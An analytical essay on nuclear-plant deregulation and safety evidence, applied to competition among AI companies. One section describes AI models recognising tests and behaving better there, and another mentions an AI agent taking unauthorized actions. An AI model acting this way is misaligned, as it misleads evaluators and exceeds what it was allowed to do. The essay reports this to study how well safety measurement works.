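Bier and colleagues had two main criteria for choosing an industry. It had to be relevant to American nuclear power and offer enough data, including people willing to give interviews. They judged relevance by how much safety depended on equipment and staff, by the industry's organization and technology, and by the kind of deregulation it had gone through. They rejected telecommunications because safety is secondary there, and trucking because it is less centralized and technically simpler.

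Airlines and railways passed both tests. Congress had deregulated their prices about twenty years earlier but kept the safety rules. Aviation also resembles nuclear power in its licensing, operator training, limits on working hours and incident reporting. British nuclear power was the closest match in technology, but Britain had started with state-owned reactors, while private companies already owned most American ones.

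Neither criterion concerned how often accidents happen or how large they can be. Requiring plenty of data even favors industries with frequent accidents, and nuclear power differs most from airlines and railways in how often accidents happen.

The team read the published research first and then interviewed managers, union representatives and safety regulators, mostly about questions the research left open or disputed. They did no statistical analysis of their own, and some companies were reluctant to discuss equipment failures and staff performance. Because their assignment was to list possible harms, they did not aim for a balanced estimate. They gave most weight to problems that had appeared in at least two of the industries and could plausibly appear at American reactors. This rule is sensible because a problem found in two industries is less likely to be peculiar to one of them.

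### The forecast of 2001

Bier and colleagues concluded that deregulation "need not be incompatible with a reasonable safety record", especially where safety also helps production. But they found problems in all three industries. Mergers had confused lines of responsibility, and companies had cut staff and relied more on overtime and contractors. British inspectors worried that reactor operators were losing in-house expertise, and began to require a safety analysis before any major reorganization.

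The team adapted these lessons to nuclear power. They expected mergers to cause less disruption at reactors than at airlines. Pilots from two merged airlines might suddenly share a cockpit, but a reactor's operators would keep most of their co-workers. The team thought large owners might be safer than small ones in the long run. A large owner can afford more specialists and is harder to bankrupt. It also has more to lose, since an accident at one reactor brings costs for all the others.

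Airlines and railways had better safety records after deregulation than before, but Bier and colleagues warned against expecting the same of reactors. Each industry had enjoyed advantages that American nuclear power might lack:

- Airlines had decades of technical progress behind them, including better flight simulators and more reliable engines. Reactors had been improving too, but research budgets were shrinking. Utilities' contributions to their joint research institute fell by almost a third between 1994 and 1996.
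- Railways became more profitable, largely because they could abandon routes that lost money, and their safety regulator was becoming more active. Some reactors might lose money in a competitive market, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced cuts to its staff and budget.
- British reactors received large subsidies after privatization, which protected their owners from financial pressure. The British inspectorate had also hired extra staff in advance.

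These advantages confound a study of the original industry, and they matter again when someone applies its result to another industry. Suppose new technology lowers accidents by 5% a year while deregulation raises them by 2%. Accidents in the original industry will fall by about 3% a year, but an industry that deregulates without the new technology will see them rise by 2% a year.

The trade publication edie reported the study under the headline *New report reveals energy deregulation will not necessarily cause nuclear danger*. The headline is accurate, but the forecast is hard to test because almost any outcome short of a disaster would be consistent with "not necessarily", and the study listed possible harms without giving their probabilities. Its most testable claim is that safety would suffer least where it also helps production.

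### Half the reactors enter the market

At the end of 1998, traditional utilities still owned every American power reactor. Companies that sold electricity at market prices took over 48 of the 103 reactors between 1999 and 2007, 36 of them by 2002, according to *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011). Some utilities sold their reactors to other companies, and others transferred them to their own unregulated subsidiaries. Economists call both kinds of transfer divestiture, or more loosely a sale.

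This was an unusual kind of competition, in which the main change was that a plant's income now depended on how much it produced. A reactor costs little to run once built, so it sells all the power it can produce, whatever its rivals do. Customers cannot tell which plant their electricity comes from, so they cannot avoid a dangerous plant as airline passengers might avoid a dangerous airline. Ownership also became more concentrated, with the three largest companies controlling over a third of the country's nuclear capacity.

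Hausman, whose study of the sales is the main test of the forecast, explains why this could help safety. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power at $60 per megawatt-hour and spends $7 of that on fuel, both typical figures in Davis and Wolfram's work. An unplanned shutdown costs the owner $53,000 an hour, or about $1.3 million a day. A regulated utility would replace the lost power by running a more expensive plant, and could usually pass much of the extra cost on to its customers.

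The same arithmetic can discourage maintenance, because many repairs require a shutdown. A five-day stop for repairs costs about $6.4 million in lost income. If skipping it risks a twenty-day breakdown that would cost $25.4 million, the repair saves money only when the chance of a breakdown is above 25%. If the chance is 20%, an owner who ignores the danger to the public will skip the repair. Hausman therefore could not predict from theory alone whether safety would improve or decline.

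The owners did run their reactors more. Davis and Wolfram found that output rose by about 10%, mainly because shutdowns were fewer and shorter, and valued the gain at $2.5 billion a year. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) replicated the increase. The extra output could have come from better management or from rushed maintenance, and only safety data could help distinguish the two.

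### Hausman's comparison

Because utilities kept about half the reactors, Hausman had the comparison group that students of airline deregulation lacked, so she could use difference-in-differences. For events that can be counted, her model is roughly

expected events per year = exp(a + b + βD)

where a is the reactor's usual level, b is the national level for that year, and D is 0 before the sale and 1 afterwards. Reactors that stayed with their utilities always have D = 0. The estimated effect of a sale is e^β − 1, so a β of −0.192 means 17% fewer events.

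She used five measures from the regulator's records: initiating events (unplanned shutdowns and other unplanned changes in power), fires, escalated enforcement actions (formal notices of violation, fines and orders), the total radiation received by workers, and the radiation received per worker. She chose these because a plant would find them hard to hide. For example, meters record the power a reactor sends to the grid, so inspectors can see when it drops.

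The table gives the estimates from an earlier version of the study in Hausman's thesis, *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), with 95% confidence intervals calculated from her standard errors. The last column adjusts for how much electricity each reactor produced.

| | Average per reactor per year, 1996–2009 | Change after sale | Change after sale, for a given output |
|---|---|---|---|
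| Initiating events | 0.86 | −17% (−36% to +6%) | −28% (−44% to −9%) |
| Fires | 0.07 | −46% (−77% to +25%) | −54% (−80% to +10%) |
| Enforcement actions | 0.44 | −35% (−60% to +6%) | −42% (−67% to −1%) |

Workers' total radiation exposure fell by an estimated 25% and the average worker's by 18%, but both estimates are very imprecise.

All five estimates suggest that safety improved, though none is significant at the 5% level without the adjustment for output. Given these estimates, a large rise in initiating events or enforcement actions is unlikely, but fires could have risen by a quarter. The estimate for fires is much less precise because American reactors had only about 100 fires from 1996 to 2009, compared with about 1,240 initiating events.

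The adjusted estimates are larger because a reactor that runs more has more time for something to go wrong. If 10% more running brings 10% more initiating events, the total effect of −17% is the sum of +10% from the extra running and −27% from everything else. The total is the relevant figure for people who live near a plant, while the adjusted figure is more useful for comparing ways to produce a fixed amount of electricity. The claim that safety improved, rather than stayed the same, relies mostly on the adjusted figures.

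Before the sales, the reactors that utilities later sold had safety records similar to the rest. From 1996 to 1998, they had 0.92 initiating events a year, compared with 1.05 at the others. But they produced only 70% of their capacity, compared with 82% at the others, because a few had been shut for long periods. Enforcement actions had also been rising at the plants that were about to be sold. Troubled plants often recover whoever owns them, so some of the later fall in enforcement actions might have happened even without a sale.

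Hausman's results did not depend on any single plant or year, and most of them held when she left out the Northeast, where most of the sales took place. But the result for initiating events did not hold when she used the dates on which states deregulated their markets instead of the dates of the sales, though deregulation dates are a cruder guide to when a plant's incentives changed.

Another problem may have made her estimates too small. Reactor owners share good practice through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. If the new owners found safer ways to work and the utilities copied them, the comparison group improved too, and the difference between the two groups understates the benefit.

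### The dispute over 2008 and 2009

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, challenged Hausman's finding on initiating events. They repeated this part of the research after correcting what they considered errors of data and method, and the effects of the sales became much smaller and less significant. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the last two years of Hausman's data, the effect was no longer significant in any of their analyses. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to the issues they had raised.

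The dispute is partly about how to build the data and the model, and otherwise about how much two years should count. Hausman had shown that dropping any one year made little difference, but dropping two together could still make a large one. By 2008 all 48 reactors had been sold, so those two years supply about a quarter of the observations on sold reactors. Removing that many observations widens the margin of error even if the true effect is the same in every year.

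The result has two reasonable explanations. Hausman found that the sold plants kept improving relative to the others. If new owners need years to retrain staff and change procedures, the benefit should be largest in the last years, and leaving those years out hides it. But two unusually good years, or something else that helped the sold plants in 2008 and 2009, would produce the same pattern. Data from the following decade could separate these explanations, because a lasting improvement would still appear in them.

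Hausman's unadjusted estimate for initiating events was not statistically significant either, so the loss of significance matters less than the smaller size of the effect. If Lei and Tsai are right, the sales may have done little to improve this measure of safety. Their results are not evidence that the sales did harm, so the two sides disagree about whether safety improved or stayed about the same.

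### A danger from outside the plant

One of the more specific warnings of 2001 concerned the electricity supply to reactors and did not come from airlines or railways. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and its cooling systems normally rely on electricity from the grid. Bier and colleagues cited the analyst Raughley, who had pointed out that utilities were selling the power stations that supplied reactors with this electricity or helped restart the grid after a blackout. With separate owners, coordination might suffer and power might take longer to return.

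In *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, Tsai examined grid faults between 1990 and 2011 that shut down an American reactor or cut off its outside power. He estimated how long reactors went without such a fault and found that the risk of one rose significantly once a region had an organized electricity market. The main reason was that electricity was traveling further and in greater volumes than the grid's designers had planned for, not that power lines were poorly maintained. The additional faults came mostly in summer, when demand peaks.

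Tsai's finding supports the general worry about the grid, although he measured how often faults happened and Raughley was concerned about recovery time. It also exposes a gap in the main test. Grid faults can affect every reactor in a region, including those that utilities kept, and difference-in-differences subtracts any new danger to the extent that both of Hausman's groups faced it. A study of the sales can therefore find that the new owners ran their plants well and still miss a risk that opening the market created.

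### How well the forecast did

Bier and colleagues were right that plants could improve production while remaining acceptably safe. Even in Lei and Tsai's figures, the sold reactors produced more power without an evident rise in unplanned shutdowns. Bier's team was also right to consider the grid and the regulator as well as the plants' owners.

Their expectation that large owners would be safer has less support. Hausman tested whether safety depended on the number of reactors a company owned and generally found no effect. Davis and Wolfram similarly found that owner size explained very little of the rise in output. It is still unclear whether they were right to warn of a difficult transition. In Hausman's quarterly figures the improvement was not immediate, which may mean that plants needed time to adjust, but the figures vary so much that a brief rise in accidents could have gone unnoticed.

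Fatigue, lost expertise and dependence on contractors are even harder to judge, because none of Hausman's five measures records them directly and they could weaken a plant for years before anything visibly went wrong.

The American result may not apply to other countries. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, extended Davis and Wolfram's analysis to nearly all the world's nuclear plants. Opening electricity markets was associated with large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada, but modest gains or none elsewhere. If safety improved in America because owners worked harder to keep their reactors running, there is little reason to expect the same improvement where reliability did not rise.

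### Catastrophes, regulators and plants near closure

Hausman warns that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that her results assume this risk rises and falls with the events she counted. That assumption is fair up to a point for initiating events, because an unplanned shutdown can be the first step towards a damaged reactor core. But her figures do not show whether the backup generators and emergency pumps would then have worked.

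The record of actual disasters cannot fill this gap. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016) estimates that, with 388 reactors in operation worldwide, there is a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. That is about one such accident per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years. By the end of 2009, the American reactors that were sold had run for roughly 400 reactor-years under their new owners. Even if the sales had made such an accident ten times as likely, the chance of seeing none in that time would have been about 90% or higher.

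Hausman's second caveat is that her explanation depends on a strong safety regulator. Some dangers, such as badly stored spent fuel or poor security, do not interrupt production by themselves, so they cost the owner income only if an inspector notices them and can close the plant. The law also limits what owners pay after a major accident, so the risk of losing income has to provide much of the incentive for safety that liability does not. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) provides some separate evidence that scrutiny matters. It found that reactors that went through longer reviews before receiving an operating license later reported fewer safety events, but this is only a correlation and depends on what plants report.

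The mechanism also depends on the plant making money. If the market price in the earlier example fell from $60 to $25, the owner would lose $18 instead of $53 for each megawatt-hour not produced, and would have only a third as much reason to prevent a shutdown. Bier and colleagues had been particularly concerned about plants that could not produce power cheaply enough to compete. Hausman's data end in 2009 and cover a period when reactors in competitive markets earned large operating profits, so they provide little evidence about such plants.

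Her last caveat concerns plants that are about to close. Suppose a repair costs $30 million and saves $5 million a year by preventing breakdowns. An owner who expects to run the reactor for another twenty years will make the repair, because it pays for itself in six. An owner who plans to close the reactor in three years would recover only half the cost, and may not make the repair unless the regulator orders it.

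## Applying the results to AI development

The 2001 forecast about nuclear plants held up fairly well, partly because the forecasters considered which advantages airlines and railways had that reactors might lack. People who use other industries to predict how AI companies will behave often skip that step. *The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the car and chemical industries as warnings. Ford learned that the fuel tank of its Pinto could explode in a rear-end collision, calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a recall, and kept selling the car. Makers of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and fire extinguishers, damaged the ozone layer without knowing it. The survey uses the drug industry as a hopeful contrast.

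None of these examples isolates the effect of competition. A monopolist could have made Ford's calculation, and the makers of CFCs would have been just as ignorant without rivals. Drug makers face both fierce competition and strict approval requirements, so their record shows at most that approval can limit the harm from competition. Even approval has limits. The survey also lists OxyContin, a painkiller that its maker kept marketing aggressively after learning it was addictive.

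The examples are more useful for finding out which conditions matter. The answers in this table are rough judgements.

| | Ford Pinto | CFCs | Prescription drugs | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can buyers judge safety? | Hardly | No | Partly, from trials | Hardly |
| Who bears the harm? | Mostly people in the car | Everyone | Patients | Users and outsiders |
| Can a regulator stop the product? | Yes, after sale | Only under new rules | Yes, before sale | Yes in the EU, hardly in the US |
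| Can the firm reverse a failure? | Partly, by recall | Only over decades | Partly, by withdrawal | Depends on the failure |
| Do rivals share defects? | Mostly not | Yes | Sometimes | Probably often |
| Is there a prize for arriving first? | Small | Small | Large | Probably large |

AI companies have the same reason to hurry as drug makers, but in the United States they don't need approval before they sell. The drug industry's example is therefore little reassurance about AI, though it is a good argument for requiring approval.

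### Where AI stands in late 2026

A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code, but not whether it would help someone build a weapon. Outside evaluators may eventually provide some of this missing safety information. Anthropic let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, study its internal data and interview its staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the researchers estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This estimate is useful, but a buyer can't use it to judge whose model is safer.

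Much of the harm would fall on people who neither built the model nor bought it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. The experts judged users and the public most vulnerable, and developers and governments most responsible for reducing the danger. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that competition in AI would lead to a catastrophe within five years if nobody added safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These are opinions, and the researchers warn against reading them as real-world frequencies.

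Lawsuits can shift some of the cost back to the companies. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, arguing that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed safety laws. He adds that liability alone is not enough. Market discipline and liability both weaken when harm is rare and larger than a company's assets.

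Regulators' powers differ by country. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission restrict a model's access to the market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most efforts to manage AI risks worldwide as voluntary. In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties (Gan, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026).

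Amodei wants the US government to be able to stop companies from releasing a dangerous model, and from training it or using it internally. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this but expects disputes, because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. AI inspectors have few tests that everyone accepts, unlike nuclear inspectors, who can close a plant over a pump that fails its test.

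Some AI failures are easy to reverse. While training a version of its early model GPT-2, OpenAI accidentally flipped a plus sign to a minus, which rewarded the most offensive text instead of the least. *The AI Risk Spectrum* recounts that the researchers were asleep and found the mistake only when training had finished. They could fix it and start again. A company can also switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot take back a model once someone has copied its weights, the numbers that make the model work.

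Many AI products build on a few general models, and companies use similar methods, so rivals may well share defects. Comparing companies would not reveal those defects.

The prize for being first is harder to assess. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect one: users generate data that improves a model, a better model helps its maker build the next one, and customers who have adapted their work to one assistant are reluctant to switch. But leads have been short so far. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Companies might still race if they expect a lead to matter more later, when AI does more of the research.

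### A model of releasing too early or too late

Choi and colleagues show how the prize for being first and the similarity of rivals' products interact. In their model, two firms each have a technology that may be unsafe. A firm can release it in the first period, and everyone then learns whether it is safe. Alternatively, the firm can spend that period on tests, which catch some unsafe technologies, and decide in the second period whether to release it. A firm that releases a safe technology early keeps more than half the market if its rival follows later.

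Suppose the tests are perfect and each technology has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A firm with the market to itself earns $1 billion per period from a safe technology and loses $4.5 billion on an unsafe one. The expected return in the first period from releasing without tests is

0.8 × $1 billion − 0.2 × $4.5 billion = −$100 million

The firms would therefore do best jointly if both waited. But suppose that a firm that releases first keeps 70% of the market instead of 50%. The extra share matters only if both technologies turn out to be safe. The chance of that would be 64% if their risks were unrelated and 80% if they were identical, so this example uses the midpoint, 72%. Releasing first is then worth 0.72 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $144 million. The table shows firm A's expected gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with both firms waiting.

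| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | −144 |
| A releases early | +44 | −50 |

A is better off releasing early whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both release early and each loses $50 million. If the first firm kept only 60% of the market, being first would be worth $72 million. Each firm would then be better off releasing early only if its rival did too, and both could end up doing so because each fears the other will. If the first firm kept 55%, both would wait.

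More similar technologies make this race more likely, because they raise the chance that both products are safe and the firms have to share the market. But similarity can have the opposite effect when tests are poor. A firm may then learn more about its own product from a rival's launch than from its own tests, so each firm prefers to let the other go first. Fewer firms release early than would be best for their joint profit.

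Making firms pay for harm may not stop the race. In the model, a lone firm has the right incentives if it pays the cost of the harm to society divided by 1 + C, where C is the benefit to consumers per dollar of profit. If consumers gain $2 for each dollar of profit, the firm should pay a third of the damage. With two firms, the prize for being first can still lead a firm to release too early.

The model also assumes that an unsafe technology always causes harm in the period of its release, and that the firm can then withdraw it without further damage. This makes early release a useful way to learn whether the technology is safe. With the figures above, a firm with no competitors and no useful tests would release a technology with up to a 31% chance of being unsafe. If it could not withdraw the technology, it would accept no more than 18%.

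The assumption fits a chatbot that gives bad advice, which users will notice and the company can correct, but not stolen weights or a defect that stays hidden for years. If the defect is hidden, a first period without visible harm will wrongly reassure both firms. Irreversible harm would make firms more cautious only to the extent that they expected to bear the losses.

### Rival companies and rival states

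Gan models how much faster companies develop AI when they race than when one rule binds them all. In his model, three companies divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research to make AI more capable. They start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and work towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, they get there in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a rule chosen to serve their joint interest, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1%.

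The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from another group's scenario, not estimates. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into making AI more capable, then calculates how strongly they must want the prize to do so. His model can therefore show what could explain a race, but not that companies race. For some inputs, it can't explain a race at all. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, for example, no desire for the prize, however strong, would make companies put half their computing power into this research.

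His comparison of policies is more useful than his percentages. When one company slows down, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry benefits much less than it would from a common rule. In the model, the White House accord does not slow the race, because audits do not reduce what each company gains from speed.

Companies seem to see the need for a common rule too. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A month later, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI progress. The statement says every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

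In the main cases of airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants, the competitors answered to a single government, so those studies provide very little evidence about rivalry between states. A government can impose a common rule on its own companies, but no authority can do so for the United States and China. A careless state will not lose customers to a careful one or be removed by bankruptcy. It may also hide its most dangerous work from everyone who could object.

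The size of a country's lead also limits how long it can slow down without falling behind. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, with rare exceptions. He favors slowing down at home, cooperating with China on safety and keeping export controls. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and will therefore probably require an agreement with China. They disagree mostly about how long safety research will take, which no study of competition can settle.

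### An experiment with a simulated race

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing one competitor to develop a technology.

In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more points. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, while a round earned a player at most 2.4. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

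The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, which makes chance findings more likely.

The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

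The finding in the title is less secure. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, for example from a 50% chance to 57%. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost no increase to 80%, and the result is not significant without an adjustment for players' first choices. After players had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and those ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so those more willing to take risks tend to be in front, which may hide some of the effect of falling behind.

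The experiment also cannot show whether competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group who developed the technology alone. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI company's mistakes could hurt millions of other people. Real companies also have engineers who object, reputations to protect and months to decide. The results are best treated as a hypothesis to test: that real companies react more to what a rival has just done than to the size of the danger.

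### When models can recognize a test

Testing that hypothesis requires a measure of safety, such as how often a company's models misbehave in tests. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that in 96% of cases an early version of one Anthropic model considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (how well its behavior matches its developers' intentions).

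Suppose company A's model breaks its rules in 4% of real tasks, but recognizes three-quarters of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will break the rules in only 1% of tests. Company B's model breaks its rules in 2% of real tasks and cannot recognize tests, so it also breaks them in 2% of tests. A researcher who compares the test results will conclude that A's model is safer, although it breaks the rules twice as often in real tasks.

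Competition could make safety tests a less reliable measure of how AI models behave in real use. If it leads companies to build more capable models, and those models are better at recognizing tests and behave better when they do, test results will improve even if behavior in real use does not. Records of workplace violations have a similar flaw, because recorded violations can fall even if actual violations do not.

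A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. Researchers can check, at least for common faults, by comparing its behavior in tests with its behavior in real use. For rare and serious faults, real use may provide no cases to compare until one has already caused harm.

### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He says that no incident prompted the decision.

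An optimist could cite the delay as proof that a company in a fierce race can still put safety first. Anthropic's history lends this some support. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. In 2026 it also paused some training for several weeks after its AI took unauthorized actions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

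But the delay also fits less flattering explanations. Better security keeps thieves from copying the company's most valuable property, so even a company that cared only about profit might wait for it. The delay may also have set the company back little, because other research continued. Lifland reports that his group's model puts the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at only two or three days, which he considers a slight underestimate.

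Investors may also have influenced the company's decision. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 and fell below their initial price of $83 the following week. ABC News reported that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have welcomed the caution, but a one-day rise can have many causes and is weak evidence of why the company acted.

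Commenters on StanislavKrym's post suggested other motives. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished training one set of models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another noticed that the delay would end around when a new Congress took office. A third thought that Chinese companies were falling behind, which made it safer to slow down. If the third commenter is right, the delay supports the pessimists' view, because Anthropic became more careful when competition eased.

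Nobody knows what Anthropic would have done without rivals. It might have waited a year, or it might have had less reason to wait because it didn't need to impress anyone with its caution. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, which suggests that competition at least made waiting a bigger sacrifice. The company's earlier training schedules and a record of how it used its computers during the delay would help rule out some explanations for it.

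### Data for a real study

To measure the effect of competition, researchers would need such records for many models from several companies. The most useful would be:

- the release date that the company planned when training began, and the actual date
- the time spent on safety testing, and any planned tests that the company dropped
- the dates of rivals' launches, and when the company learned of them
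- the problems that evaluators found, and whether the company fixed them before release

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee, could record the dropped tests and unfixed problems that the public never sees. To allow comparisons, they would have to use the same definitions at every company and be free to publish what they found.

A researcher could then ask whether companies cut testing short when a rival launches a model unexpectedly. Launch dates alone would not be enough to answer this, since two companies may release models in the same month because both received new chips, and a company may hurry its launch because it has heard a rival is nearly ready. The best cases to study would be launches whose dates changed for reasons unrelated to the other company, such as a fire at a data center.

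Even a well-designed study could take years. Suppose testing takes 40 days on average and typically varies by 20 days from one model to another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-day cut in testing, a study would need about 63 releases that coincide with a rival's surprise launch and 63 that don't. If five companies each release four major models a year, and half of those releases coincide with a surprise launch, collecting them would take a little over six years. Detecting a 5-day cut would take 25 years.

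Testing time is also only a rough measure of how thoroughly a company tests. A company that uses AI to run its tests may do more testing in ten days than it used to do in forty, so the evaluators should record what the company tested as well as how long it spent.

New policies could provide natural but imperfect comparisons. Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days before using each model that advances the frontier to help improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A researcher might compare Anthropic with companies that have no such rule, before and after the rule takes effect. But if those companies slow down in response, as they do to some extent in Gan's model, or speed up to take the lead, the comparison no longer shows what would have happened without the rule. Differences between state laws would not help much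 either if companies release the same model nationwide.

Amodei also wants the law to require companies to disclose serious incidents. The number of recorded incidents would probably jump when such a law took effect, even if AI had not become more dangerous. Researchers would therefore need evaluators to start counting incidents before the law changed and to keep counting them the same way afterwards.
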